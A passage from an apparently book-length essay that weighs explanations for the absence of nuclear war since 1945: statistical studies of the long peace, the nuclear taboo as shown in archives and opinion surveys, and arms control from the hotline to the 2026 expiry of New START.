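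Michael Doyle argued in 1983 that liberal democracies don't fight one another. That would explain the peace between France and West Germany, but not the peace between the superpowers.

The political scientist Mark Zacher thought that states had come to treat borders as fixed. If he was right, there should be fewer wars of conquest everywhere, including in regions that no nuclear power protects. This norm could in principle have restrained Moscow, but it was weak in 1945, when the Soviet Union had just annexed the Baltic states. Russia's annexations in Ukraine show that the norm still doesn't bind a determined great power.

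Steven Pinker, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), credits peace between the great powers to a broad change in attitudes to violence, which should affect many kinds of violence, not only relations between nuclear powers. He cites Argentina's invasion of the Falklands as evidence that the bomb frightened nobody. The historian Lawrence Freedman replies in Engelsberg Ideas' *Can nuclear deterrence preserve the Long Peace between major powers?* (2015) that the junta expected no military response and that Britain had not tried to deter it. Freedman also doubts that attitudes formed in peacetime would survive a major war. The Second World War began with restraints on bombing civilians, but within about a year air raids on large cities were becoming common.

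Trade and democracy are most useful for explaining peace within the West. The argument that the two countries most able to start a nuclear war would have stayed at peace without deterrence still depends mainly on Mueller's premises.

### Whether the long peace is a real change

These explanations assume that the world became more peaceful after 1945. It may only have been lucky, because wars differ so much in size that a few decades without a huge one are weak evidence that war became less likely or less severe.

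In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) uses people's heights to illustrate the problem. If Americans' heights varied the way the sizes of wars do, but kept their current average, 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring them in random order would find long runs of tiny people and might conclude that giants had died out.

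Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Clauset's data come from the Correlates of War project and cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Above about 7,000 deaths, their sizes fit a power law:

Probability of a war with x deaths ∝ x^(−1.53)

On this curve, the chance that a war exceeds a given size falls by only about 70 per cent when the size rises tenfold. Of the wars that kill more than 10,000 soldiers, roughly 30 per cent would kill more than 100,000 and 9 per cent more than a million.

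Clauset counted a war as large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Period | Large wars begun | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

To test whether chance could explain the later lull, Clauset simulated many histories in which each war kept its starting year but had its size drawn at random from the whole record. About 62 per cent of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as 1940–2003. The lull would have to continue at the same rate for about another century to become statistically distinguishable from chance.

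The 62 per cent figure counts a lull anywhere in the 181 years, but people who credit the bomb or the memory of the Second World War have a reason to look at the years after 1945 in particular. At the average rate for the whole period, the chance of five or fewer large wars in one chosen stretch of 64 years is about 15 per cent, much lower but still not low enough to rule out luck. The table also shows that the era of the world wars was unusual. Only nine large wars began between 1823 and 1913, or one every ten years, which is not far from the postwar rate.

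In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) studied 565 events from the past two thousand years that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civil wars and some mass killings by dictators. Using methods that insurers and engineers apply to rare disasters, they found that conflicts killing at least 5 million people had come about 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts arrive at random at that rate, there is a slightly better than even chance of going 60 years without one. Historians' death tolls for early wars can be wrong by a factor of ten, but the results changed little when Cirillo and Taleb varied the figures. They present their results as contradicting the idea of a long peace, although they concede that the data support neither side on whether violence has changed.

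The political scientist Bear Braumoeller tested several meanings of a "decline" in war separately in the book *Only the Dead* (2019). National Geographic reports that Braumoeller objects to counting deaths per head of population because almost anything a state does will seem to decline when divided by a fast-growing population. Braumoeller looked instead at how often states use force and how deadly the resulting wars become. According to a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), the typical rate of starting conflicts, leaving aside the world wars, quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War and then fell by more than half, which makes it harder to date the improvement to 1945.

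Braumoeller found no fall in how deadly wars become once they start. In the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he estimates that a war with 1,000 battle deaths has about a 2 per cent chance of becoming as devastating to the combatants as the First World War. He credits international orders, such as the Western alliance, with keeping peace among their members, but thinks they raise the risk of war with rival orders.

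Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), a team in Oslo, studied nearly the same wars as Clauset and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, they used data on battle deaths in 95 wars from 1816 to 2007. They allowed the distribution of war sizes to change at an unknown date and looked for the date that best fit the data, which was 1950. Nygård told the University of Oslo's magazine Apollon that wars after the Korean War killed a quarter as many people as those before it.

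These results conflict less than they seem to. Clauset tested whether the record could have arisen without any change in the underlying risk of war, but large wars are so rare that such a test would often miss a real change. The Oslo team looked for the date at which a change would best fit the record. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan (2019) also searched for changes and found them around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994. The changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, suggest that the early twentieth century was exceptionally violent and that the end of that period accounts for part of the long peace.

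The date when the long peace began is uncertain, and it matters for the argument about nuclear weapons. According to PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, an earlier analysis by Cunen and Hjort put the clearest break in 1965. Both superpowers could destroy each other by then, so that date would fit Jervis's argument. A break in 1945 or 1950 would have come before the Soviet Union could do much damage to American cities, and would better fit the explanation that memories of the world war kept the peace.

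A more basic limitation of all these studies is that they count wars between any two states, and some count civil wars too, while the long peace concerns only great powers. Clauset raises the possibility that Europe became more peaceful while Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia became less so, leaving the world total unchanged. Great-power wars have been too few to test separately with much confidence.

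Recent fighting gives little support to the idea that war in general is dying out. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in any year since its records began in 1946, though most were civil wars. The war in Ukraine, which began after the Oslo team's data end, has killed far more soldiers than the number Clauset uses to define a large war. It has not led to direct war between Russia and NATO, so the long peace has lasted despite the rise in violence elsewhere.

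### The danger that would remain

If Mueller is right, nuclear deterrence protected the superpowers from an attack that neither wanted to make. The remaining danger was an accident or a war begun by mistake, which the threat of retaliation does little to prevent.

A lack of hostile intent gives some protection against false alarms, because officers are more likely to doubt a warning if they can think of no reason for the enemy to attack. But this requires them to know that the enemy has no such intent. Mastny's discovery about the Warsaw Pact is less comforting here, because planners who always assumed that NATO would strike first had less reason to doubt a report that it had.

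## The case that a taboo against nuclear use held

Since 1945, nuclear states have fought many wars against countries without nuclear weapons, and have lost some of them without using their own. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam, as the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. Fear of nuclear retaliation explains little of this restraint. Reluctance to go to war doesn't explain it either, because these states were already fighting.

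The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) that leaders had come to see nuclear use as illegitimate. The taboo is this belief, not the record of non-use it is meant to explain. Tannenwald doesn't claim that the taboo explains most of that record, only that the overall pattern makes no sense without it. Some leaders hold back because they think nuclear use is wrong. Others don't share that belief but want to avoid other people's outrage.

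There was no taboo against using nuclear weapons in 1945. American and British bombers had already burned down whole cities, and most officials who knew of the atomic bomb assumed that the United States would use it when it was ready.

### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf

China's entry into the Korean War in November 1950 brought American forces close to disaster. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb the year before and could do little to threaten the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still advised against using atomic weapons. They had a small stockpile that might be needed in Europe, saw few good targets, and thought an indecisive strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Diplomats added that the world would react far more strongly to an atomic attack than to a conventional one with the same military results. When Truman let slip at a press conference that atomic weapons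 were under consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, rushed to Washington.

The best evidence for the taboo comes from President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, who both wanted to get rid of it. The National Security Council discussed nuclear use seven times in the spring of 1953, soon after Eisenhower took office in January. In March he and Dulles agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed, but Dulles admitted that the United States could not use one given the state of world opinion. They were speaking in private about a restraint they resented, so they had no obvious reason to invent it. But the restraint was not strong. In May the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the Korean peace talks failed, and China accepted terms a few weeks later. Tannenwald thinks the taboo gained time, but no one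 knows whether it would have lasted through another year of stalemate.

The United States had plenty of nuclear warheads and targets during the Vietnam War, but it did not use nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, later said that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply had played very little part in this, although officials did worry about a wider war with China. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, privately advised both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first. In early 1968, with a marine base at Khe Sanh under siege, the American commander set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Officials in Washington soon closed it down because they feared a leak.

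Richard Nixon had fewer scruples about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his aides drew up Duck Hook, a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge antiwar protests that October. Tannenwald sees little reason to think he would have refrained if he could have kept the strikes secret.

By the 1991 Gulf War, American officials hardly discussed using nuclear weapons. When asked about tactical nuclear weapons, John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly replied, "we just don't do things like that." Iraq had no nuclear weapons, while American and allied ships in the region carried nearly a thousand. The first President Bush decided beforehand not to use them even if Iraq used chemical weapons, although the administration hinted otherwise to Saddam Hussein.

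### A moral belief, a reputation or a convenient line

The political scientist T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), thinks that "taboo" is too strong a word for a restraint that still lets states plan and threaten first use. He calls it a tradition and says it survives mainly because leaders expect that breaking it would ruin their country's reputation and set a precedent for others.

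Schelling explained the restraint partly as a focal point, a solution that people converge on because everyone can see it. "No nuclear weapons" is a clear limit in a war, whereas "only small ones" invites argument about what counts as small. Two enemies could respect the first limit without any moral belief. Tannenwald (2005) replies in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* that this limit was not always obvious. In 1956 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs predicted that the world would come to accept the use of nuclear weapons, and it took years of politics to set them apart from other weapons.

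These accounts overlap, and Schelling also wrote of a taboo, but they predict different behaviour in unusual cases, such as a strike that nobody would ever find out about. A leader who thinks nuclear use is wrong should still refuse, while one who cares about reputation might accept. Nixon seems to have been the second kind.

If the focal point is what matters, officials would reject even a nuclear device that did no more harm than an ordinary bomb. The weapons physicist Samuel Cohen came close to testing this in 1965. He described to State Department planners several imaginary weapons that would use a nuclear explosion to propel metal projectiles, so that the target suffered only conventional damage. The planners opposed all of them, even one that would be detonated inside the United States. Concern for the people at the target can't explain the planners' opposition.

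The evidence for a purely moral refusal is weaker, because much of it dates from long after the events. Truman later recalled that he could not order the slaughter of 25 million people. In 1997 McNamara insisted that world opinion had nothing to do with the decision not to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. He said the decision was made because their use was morally unacceptable and militarily undesirable.

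### Whether the weapons were worth using

McNamara's second reason may have been enough. In 1967 four physicists advising the Pentagon studied the use of tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam and concluded that the weapons would do little against troops dispersed in forest, and that American bases would be much better targets if the other side ever got some. In the Gulf War, General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the defence secretary that they should not even think about nuclear weapons. But Powell's memoir describes a staff study which found that seriously damaging a single Iraqi armoured division in the desert would take a considerable number of them.

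Tannenwald replies that such military judgements depended partly on the taboo. In Korea, officers tended to find good targets if they favoured using the bomb and none if they opposed it. A Johns Hopkins University research team reported in 1951 that there were many large targets, but that American forces had hardly trained to hit them. Tannenwald attributes this lack of training partly to Truman's dislike of the weapons. That is plausible for Korea, but as a general rule it would make the theory very hard to refute, because any military objection could count as an effect of the taboo.

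Minutes written at the time could help show whether a taboo or strategic calculation restrained officials. The strongest evidence for a taboo would be a private discussion in which officials expected a strike to succeed without retaliation but rejected it as wrong. The minutes from 1953 come closest to this, but they show leaders worrying about other people's morals. Discussions that covered only targets, stockpiles and escalation would support strategic calculation, especially if officials changed their minds when the numbers changed. A lack of recorded discussion wouldn't favor either explanation, because officials rarely discuss an option they consider unthinkable or useless.

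Fear of setting a precedent is harder to classify, because a government might hold back out of self-interest, to avoid encouraging others to use nuclear weapons against it later. Tannenwald found little sign of this worry in the Korean records, but it was prominent by 1991. Nearly all of this evidence is American, and Tannenwald grants that a democracy with a free press may be an easy case for the theory. Soviet records on Afghanistan would be a harder test.

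### What people tell pollsters

Leaders in 1953 and 1969 worried about public outrage, so it matters whether the public would have been outraged. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a remote site in Syria. When a nuclear and a conventional strike were equally likely to destroy the site, fewer than one in five preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, about half preferred it. Those who still opposed it seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent.

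Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, made the choice more like Truman's. In July 2015 the polling firm YouGov gave a representative sample of Americans a mock news story about a war that Iran had started by attacking an American ship. The president could march on Tehran, at a cost of 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb a city to shock Iran into surrender. Each respondent read about one kind of bombing. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) gives the results:

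| Attack on the city | Iranian civilians killed | Preferred it to the invasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 55.6% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 47.7% |

About 59 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered either nuclear strike. Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion was unlikely to seriously restrain a president in wartime, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017). The table does show some aversion to nuclear weapons themselves, since support was 11 points lower for the nuclear strike than for a conventional one with the same death toll.

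In the autumn of 2024, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues put a similar scenario to 2,957 American adults and varied the number of soldiers at risk (*When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, 2026). About 14 per cent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians when the story gave no figure for American deaths, and 50 per cent did when 40,000 soldiers were at risk. For a strike that would kill 2 million, support rose from about 15 to 36 per cent. More than a fifth preferred a nuclear strike even when it would save only 100 soldiers, which in the version with 2 million deaths meant killing 20,000 civilians for each soldier saved.

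These figures are lower than those from 2015, even with twice as many soldiers at risk. The difference is not enough to conclude that the taboo has recovered, because the later sample came from a panel of paid volunteers, with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and the wording differed.

Surveys elsewhere have also found substantial support for nuclear use. In experiments in the United States and India described in Lawfare, people were no less willing to support nuclear use by an allied or partner country than by their own. Between 37 and 54 per cent supported it when a foreign country attacked, though none of the imaginary targets had nuclear weapons. Leaders used to assume that foreigners would object more than their own citizens. Schwartz (2024) quotes NSC 68, an American planning document from 1950, which predicted this about a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Janina Dill,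 with Sagan and Valentino, ran experiments in Britain, France and Israel as well, and again found many people willing to support a nuclear strike that worked better than the alternative.

### Why officials may differ from the public

Presidents do not decide by opinion poll, and officials who handle nuclear weapons know more about them than most survey respondents do. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of Cold War games in which American officials and officers acted out crises, and found that the players were usually reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Whether that reluctance reflected morality or a better grasp of escalation, it limits what the surveys can show about leaders.

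The surveys are also unrealistic because they present fictitious scenarios without real political stakes (Gelpi and Assaf 2020). A respondent reads one article and answers at once, whereas in a real war allies, churches, generals and foreign governments would be arguing in public. The surveys include nothing like Attlee's flight to Washington. But respondents also don't feel the anger of a country that has just lost thousands of soldiers, so Sagan and Valentino consider their test conservative.

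The surveys seriously weaken the claim that ordinary Americans find nuclear use unthinkable. They do less to weaken the claim that leaders expect a backlash if they order it. That expectation could restrain a president even if it were mistaken, but a president who read the polls might stop believing it.

### Russia's threats over Ukraine

The most serious recent test came in the autumn of 2022. In September the Ukrainian army routed Russian forces near Kharkiv. Vladimir Putin then announced a mobilisation and said Russia would use all available means to defend its territory, adding that this was not a bluff. Nine days later, while announcing the annexation of four Ukrainian regions, he said the United States had set a precedent by bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki. American intelligence agencies had reports of Russian officers discussing tactical nuclear weapons. According to later press accounts,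 some analysts put the chance of their use at about 50 per cent if Russia's lines in the south collapsed. William Burns, then director of the CIA, later said the risk had been real.

Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, but deterrence still applied because Washington privately threatened Russia with catastrophic consequences if it used them. The taboo was also visible. In early November the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons in the war, and later that month the G20 countries, including Russia, signed a declaration calling both inadmissible. Russia depended on China and India for trade, so their disapproval could have been costly. Restraint for that reason is closer to Paul's tradition than to a moral taboo.

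Putin's own explanation was that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political or military sense. That may have been true, since Ukrainian troops were spread along a very long front. The Russian army also avoided the feared collapse. It withdrew from the city of Kherson in fairly good order in November, so nobody learned what Putin would have done if thousands of his soldiers had been trapped there.

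Russia revised its nuclear doctrine in November 2024 to widen the conditions for use. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, the kind of attack that the doctrine lists as possible grounds for a nuclear reply. Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones. It has faced few consequences for its nuclear threats, which suggests that the taboo restrains threats much less than use. Tannenwald had already concluded in 2018 that the taboo was weakening.

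That same June the United States attacked Iran's buried enrichment plant at Fordow, a target much like the hypothetical ones in the surveys. It used conventional bombs, although experts doubted that these could destroy the deepest halls. The 2026 war between the two countries has not gone nuclear either. Both cases are consistent with a taboo, but the Fordow raid put few American lives at risk, and in the surveys the prospect of heavy American losses raises support for nuclear use most.

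Technology may make it harder for states to refrain from nuclear use. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article on why they refrain, argues that dividing the explanations into "rational" and "normative" hides important differences between them. For instance, an objection to killing civilians is weaker when an accurate, low-yield weapon is aimed at troops in a desert, but an objection to any nuclear explosion still applies in full.

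### Whether anyone designed the taboo

Many people tried to establish a taboo against using nuclear weapons. Tannenwald credits a worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and states without the bomb with stigmatising the weapons despite determined American resistance. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki described publicly what the bombs had done to them. Their organisation, Nihon Hidankyo, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024, and the prize committee credited the survivors with helping to establish the taboo. Once the taboo had formed, treaties reinforced it.

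The taboo also had causes that were unplanned or had other aims. The Soviet Union encouraged the stigma while it was far behind in the arms race, when discrediting the bomb hurt mainly the United States. Each year without nuclear use, whatever the reason, made the next use look more shocking. Truman's small stockpile and China's decision to settle the Korean War in 1953 helped build a tradition that officials could appeal to in 1991, so some of the taboo's later strength may rest on early luck.

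The campaigners meet the first condition for design, since they meant to prevent nuclear war, but it is harder to show that they did. Duck Hook is the best candidate. However, the crowds of October 1969 were protesting the Vietnam War as a whole and knew nothing of the plan. If Nixon had faced a smaller anti-war movement, or had found a way to keep the strikes secret, the stigma might not have been enough to stop him.

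Who is in charge also affects how well the taboo would hold under slightly different circumstances. Slovic and colleagues scored respondents on eight attitudes, such as support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. Those who held five or more were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those who held one or none. Since the retreat in Korea in 1950, no American president has had to choose between using nuclear weapons and possibly losing an army.

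## The case for treaties, hotlines and shared rules

Deterrence and the taboo give a leader who is considering a nuclear strike reasons to hold back. Treaties, hotlines and rules for rival armed forces are meant to keep leaders from reaching that point, by limiting how many countries have the bomb and making it less likely that an accident is mistaken for an attack. Diplomats wrote these aims into the agreements, but it is much less clear how far the agreements achieved them.

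### Fewer countries with the bomb

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told a press conference that ten might have them by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, but only nine have them today.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, may have helped humanity survive the nuclear age. It let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons for the time being. Other members promised never to build any and to let international inspectors check their civilian nuclear material. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament. A government that wanted the bomb only because its neighbour might build one could now give up the idea with less risk.

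Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs that could fight a nuclear war, while 20 would form 190. Most of those pairs would be on good terms, as Britain and France are, but every extra arsenal is another place where an accident or false alarm could happen. Waltz thought the slow spread of nuclear weapons would make the world more peaceful, so he would not have counted it as a success that fewer states acquired them than forecast.

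The gap between Kennedy's forecast and what happened also makes the Non-Proliferation Treaty look more effective than it was. Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban, and said his forecast would come true "unless we are successful". Many of the countries that worried American officials could build a bomb but had not decided to. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to want one, and in the mid-1970s Washington stopped a South Korean programme by putting the alliance in question. The treaty helped with such pressure, because a secret programme would now break a promise as well as displease Washington.

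Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have a good but imperfect record. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea is the only country to have joined and later tested a bomb, and it announced its withdrawal before testing. Iraq ran a large secret programme as a member in the 1980s, and inspectors discovered its extent only after Iraq's defeat in 1991. Countries that don't want the bomb are also more likely to join, so comparing members with non-members proves little. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study and still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. They did this by estimating how willing each government was to join such treaties in general, which is a rough guide to how much it wanted the bomb.

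### Hotlines and rules for rival forces

In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which urgent messages had taken hours to arrive, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. They chose a teletype link over a telephone because written messages were easier to translate accurately and gave leaders time to think. The hotline is valuable because it lets one government explain an alarming move before the other reacts.

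On the fourth day of the Six-Day War, in June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast, killing 34 of its crew. The US Navy sent aircraft from a carrier towards the ship. Egypt, whose main ally was the Soviet Union, had been claiming that American planes were bombing it, so Moscow could have mistaken the flight for an attack. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message on to the Egyptian president.

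This meets much of the test for design, because something went wrong and leaders used the hotline for its intended purpose. But nobody knows whether Moscow would otherwise have misread the flight, and even a misreading would have been several steps from nuclear war. The hotline could also carry threats. Two days later Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop advancing into Syria. Johnson moved the American fleet closer to the Syrian coast while telling Kosygin that he was pressing Israel to stop, and a ceasefire took hold that day.

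A hotline also can't guarantee that a message is true. A leader planning a surprise attack would send the same reassurances as one who wasn't, so the line helps mainly when neither side wants war and each partly believes that the other doesn't. It also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

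The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 addressed the more routine danger of confrontations between Soviet and American warships. For years the ships had shadowed each other, cut across each other's bows and aimed their guns for practice, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement banned simulated attacks and required ships to signal their manoeuvres and the two navies to meet every year to review complaints. In 1985 John Lehman, the American navy secretary and a critic of the Soviet Union, said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s.

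Officers did not always follow the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. During the Middle East war of October 1973, Soviet ships rehearsed attacks on American carriers in the Mediterranean. The agreement probably prevented some collisions, though few would have led to war. It also removed a little of the risk on which Schelling's kind of deterrence depends, but both navies evidently thought they could do without that risk.

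### Limits and inspections

Limits on weapons are meant to reduce the fear that the other side might strike first and avoid serious retaliation. Suppose two rivals have 2,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack would destroy three-quarters of the victim's. The remaining 500 are more than enough to deter. But if the attacker has a national defence that can stop 95 per cent of them, only 25 get through, and a desperate leader might accept that. The victim, expecting this, has reason to build many more warheads or to launch on warning. If treaty limits allow the attacker only 100 interceptors, at least 400 warheads get through and neither side has to rush to launch.

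The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty imposed that kind of limit in 1972. Other agreements capped the weapons themselves.

| Agreement | Signed | Main limits | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | 100 missile interceptors at each of two sites, later at one | United States withdrew, 2002 |
| SALT I (interim agreement) | 1972 | Number of long-range missile launchers frozen | Expired, 1977 |
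| INF Treaty | 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | United States withdrew, 2019 |
| START I | 1991 | 6,000 long-range warheads each, by the treaty's counting rules | Expired, 2009 |
| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Expired, 2026 |

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty gave leaders more time to decide how to respond to a warning of attack. American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could hit targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes, a third of the time a missile from the United States would take. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty, and each sent inspectors to watch the other do it.

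Inspections also stop governments from planning for the worst. In the late 1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. It had about four in 1961, but by then the United States had begun a build-up to a thousand. Satellites corrected that mistake without a treaty, but they can't see how many warheads a missile carries. New START let inspectors check this in person. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* notes that the treaty provided for 18 inspections a year and data exchanges every six months.

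The effect of treaties on the size of arsenals is easy to exaggerate. In *New START on the Brink*, Liang and Kimball (2026) credit a series of agreements with the cuts since the Cold War, and the world total has fallen by 83 per cent since 1986. But SALT I froze launchers without limiting the warheads on each missile, so the United States and the Soviet Union added more warheads to each, and the world total grew by more than half between 1972 and the 1986 peak. Many of the later cuts involved short-range weapons that no treaty covered. In the autumn of 1991 George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of these weapons, with no inspections. The end of the Cold War made both the negotiated and the unilateral cuts possible.

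### Whether treaties come too late or too easily

Several of the worst crises came before any of these institutions existed. The hotline opened in August 1963, after the Korean War, the Cuban missile crisis and two crises over Berlin. Arms control therefore cannot explain why there was no nuclear war in the 18 years after the Second World War.

A defender of these institutions can reply that leaders built them in response to frightening crises, and that nothing quite as bad as October 1962 has happened since. The institutions could explain this, but so could other changes in the same years. Both superpowers put missiles on submarines, which reduced the pressure to strike first, and the Berlin Wall removed the main quarrel in Europe. In October 1973, with the hotline and the rules at sea in place, the United States still raised the alert level of its nuclear forces during a crisis in the Middle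 East.

A second objection is that rivals sign treaties only when they already get on. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control is possible only between countries that do not need it. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the related argument in 1996 that governments comply with most treaties because they require little. The INF talks fit this objection well. They collapsed in 1983, when relations were at their worst, and succeeded once Gorbachev had decided to end the arms race.

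The dates of some other agreements fit less well. Soviet leaders signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the ABM Treaty and SALT I in May 1972, less than three weeks after Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnamese harbours that Soviet ships were using. ABC News' *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* (2026) points out that the two governments kept arms control separate from their other quarrels for decades.

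An agreement signed in a calm year can also be useful in a bad one. The hotline was little needed when it was set up in 1963, but it was available during the Six-Day War in 1967. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, as leverage against American aid to Ukraine, but continued to honour the limits, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*. A sceptic would say that the limits were easy to keep because Russia had no wish to exceed them. That may be true, but each side still gained from knowing that Russia had no such wish.

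This selection problem is worse for limits on weapons than for hotlines. Weapons limits require years of bargaining and a degree of trust, so they tend to come after the danger has eased. A hotline costs almost nothing and gives neither side a military advantage, which is why the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on one within a year of the Cuban missile crisis.

### The end of New START

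Arms control was in decline long before New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States left the ABM Treaty to build missile defences, and left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump at first called this a good idea, but Washington had not formally replied when the treaty expired, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Trump then said he wanted a new and better treaty. American officials objected that New START did not cover Russia's short-range weapons and that a treaty with only one nuclear power no longer made sense. China replied that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage because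 the countries with the two largest arsenals should reduce them first.

Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Axios reported talks on a six-month understanding along those lines, which the Kremlin confirmed but Washington did not. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two countries were not discussing the limits.

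On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985. The five recognised nuclear powers had affirmed it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and eight months before Putin's nuclear threats. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the declaration contained no steps towards limits, but that Xi did not repeat China's usual refusal to negotiate before the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reports that the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said the day after the meeting that there were no grounds to expect formal talks.

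A modest agreement looks possible in theory. *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) proposes that the United States, Russia and China pledge to stay below New START's limit of 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. The United States last declared 659 and Russia 540, and Lewis puts China at about 492, or 642 if it fills all its silos. None of them would have to dismantle anything, and satellites could count the missiles and bombers. However, the pledge would not limit warheads, so all three could keep adding them to existing missiles.

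The NPT is under strain too. Its review conference in May ended in deadlock over Iran, after deadlocks in 2015 and 2022 (Goodman, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, 2026). In late November the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said parliament could quickly pass a law to leave the treaty once the leadership decided to (Parlamentskaya Gazeta, *Fars*, 2026). Iran would be the second country to leave, after North Korea.

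### What the expiry can show

The absence of nuclear war during ten months without New START is almost no evidence about the treaty's effect. If the treaty had halved the yearly risk of nuclear war from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of avoiding one for ten months would be 99.2 per cent with the treaty and 98.3 per cent without it. Even a decade without nuclear war would be very weak evidence about whether the treaty had reduced the risk.

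The size of the arsenals will be better evidence, but it will take time to emerge. Both countries could put stored warheads back on existing missiles within months or a few years, while new missiles and submarines take much longer. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, has warned that Russia could move faster in such a race. If neither country exceeds the old limits by the early 2030s, sceptics will have a good case that the treaty only recorded what both wanted anyway. If both exceed them, the treaty's defenders will blame its expiry, but China's build-up gives the United States a separate reason to expand. The selection problem also applies in reverse, because the poor relations that ended the treaty could cause an arms race by themselves.

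The United States and Russia last exchanged figures on their nuclear forces in September 2022. In its report on 2024, the State Department judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of that year, but it could not be sure. Inspections and data exchanges would have made the question much easier to settle.

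## Safeguards built into the weapons: the always/never dilemma

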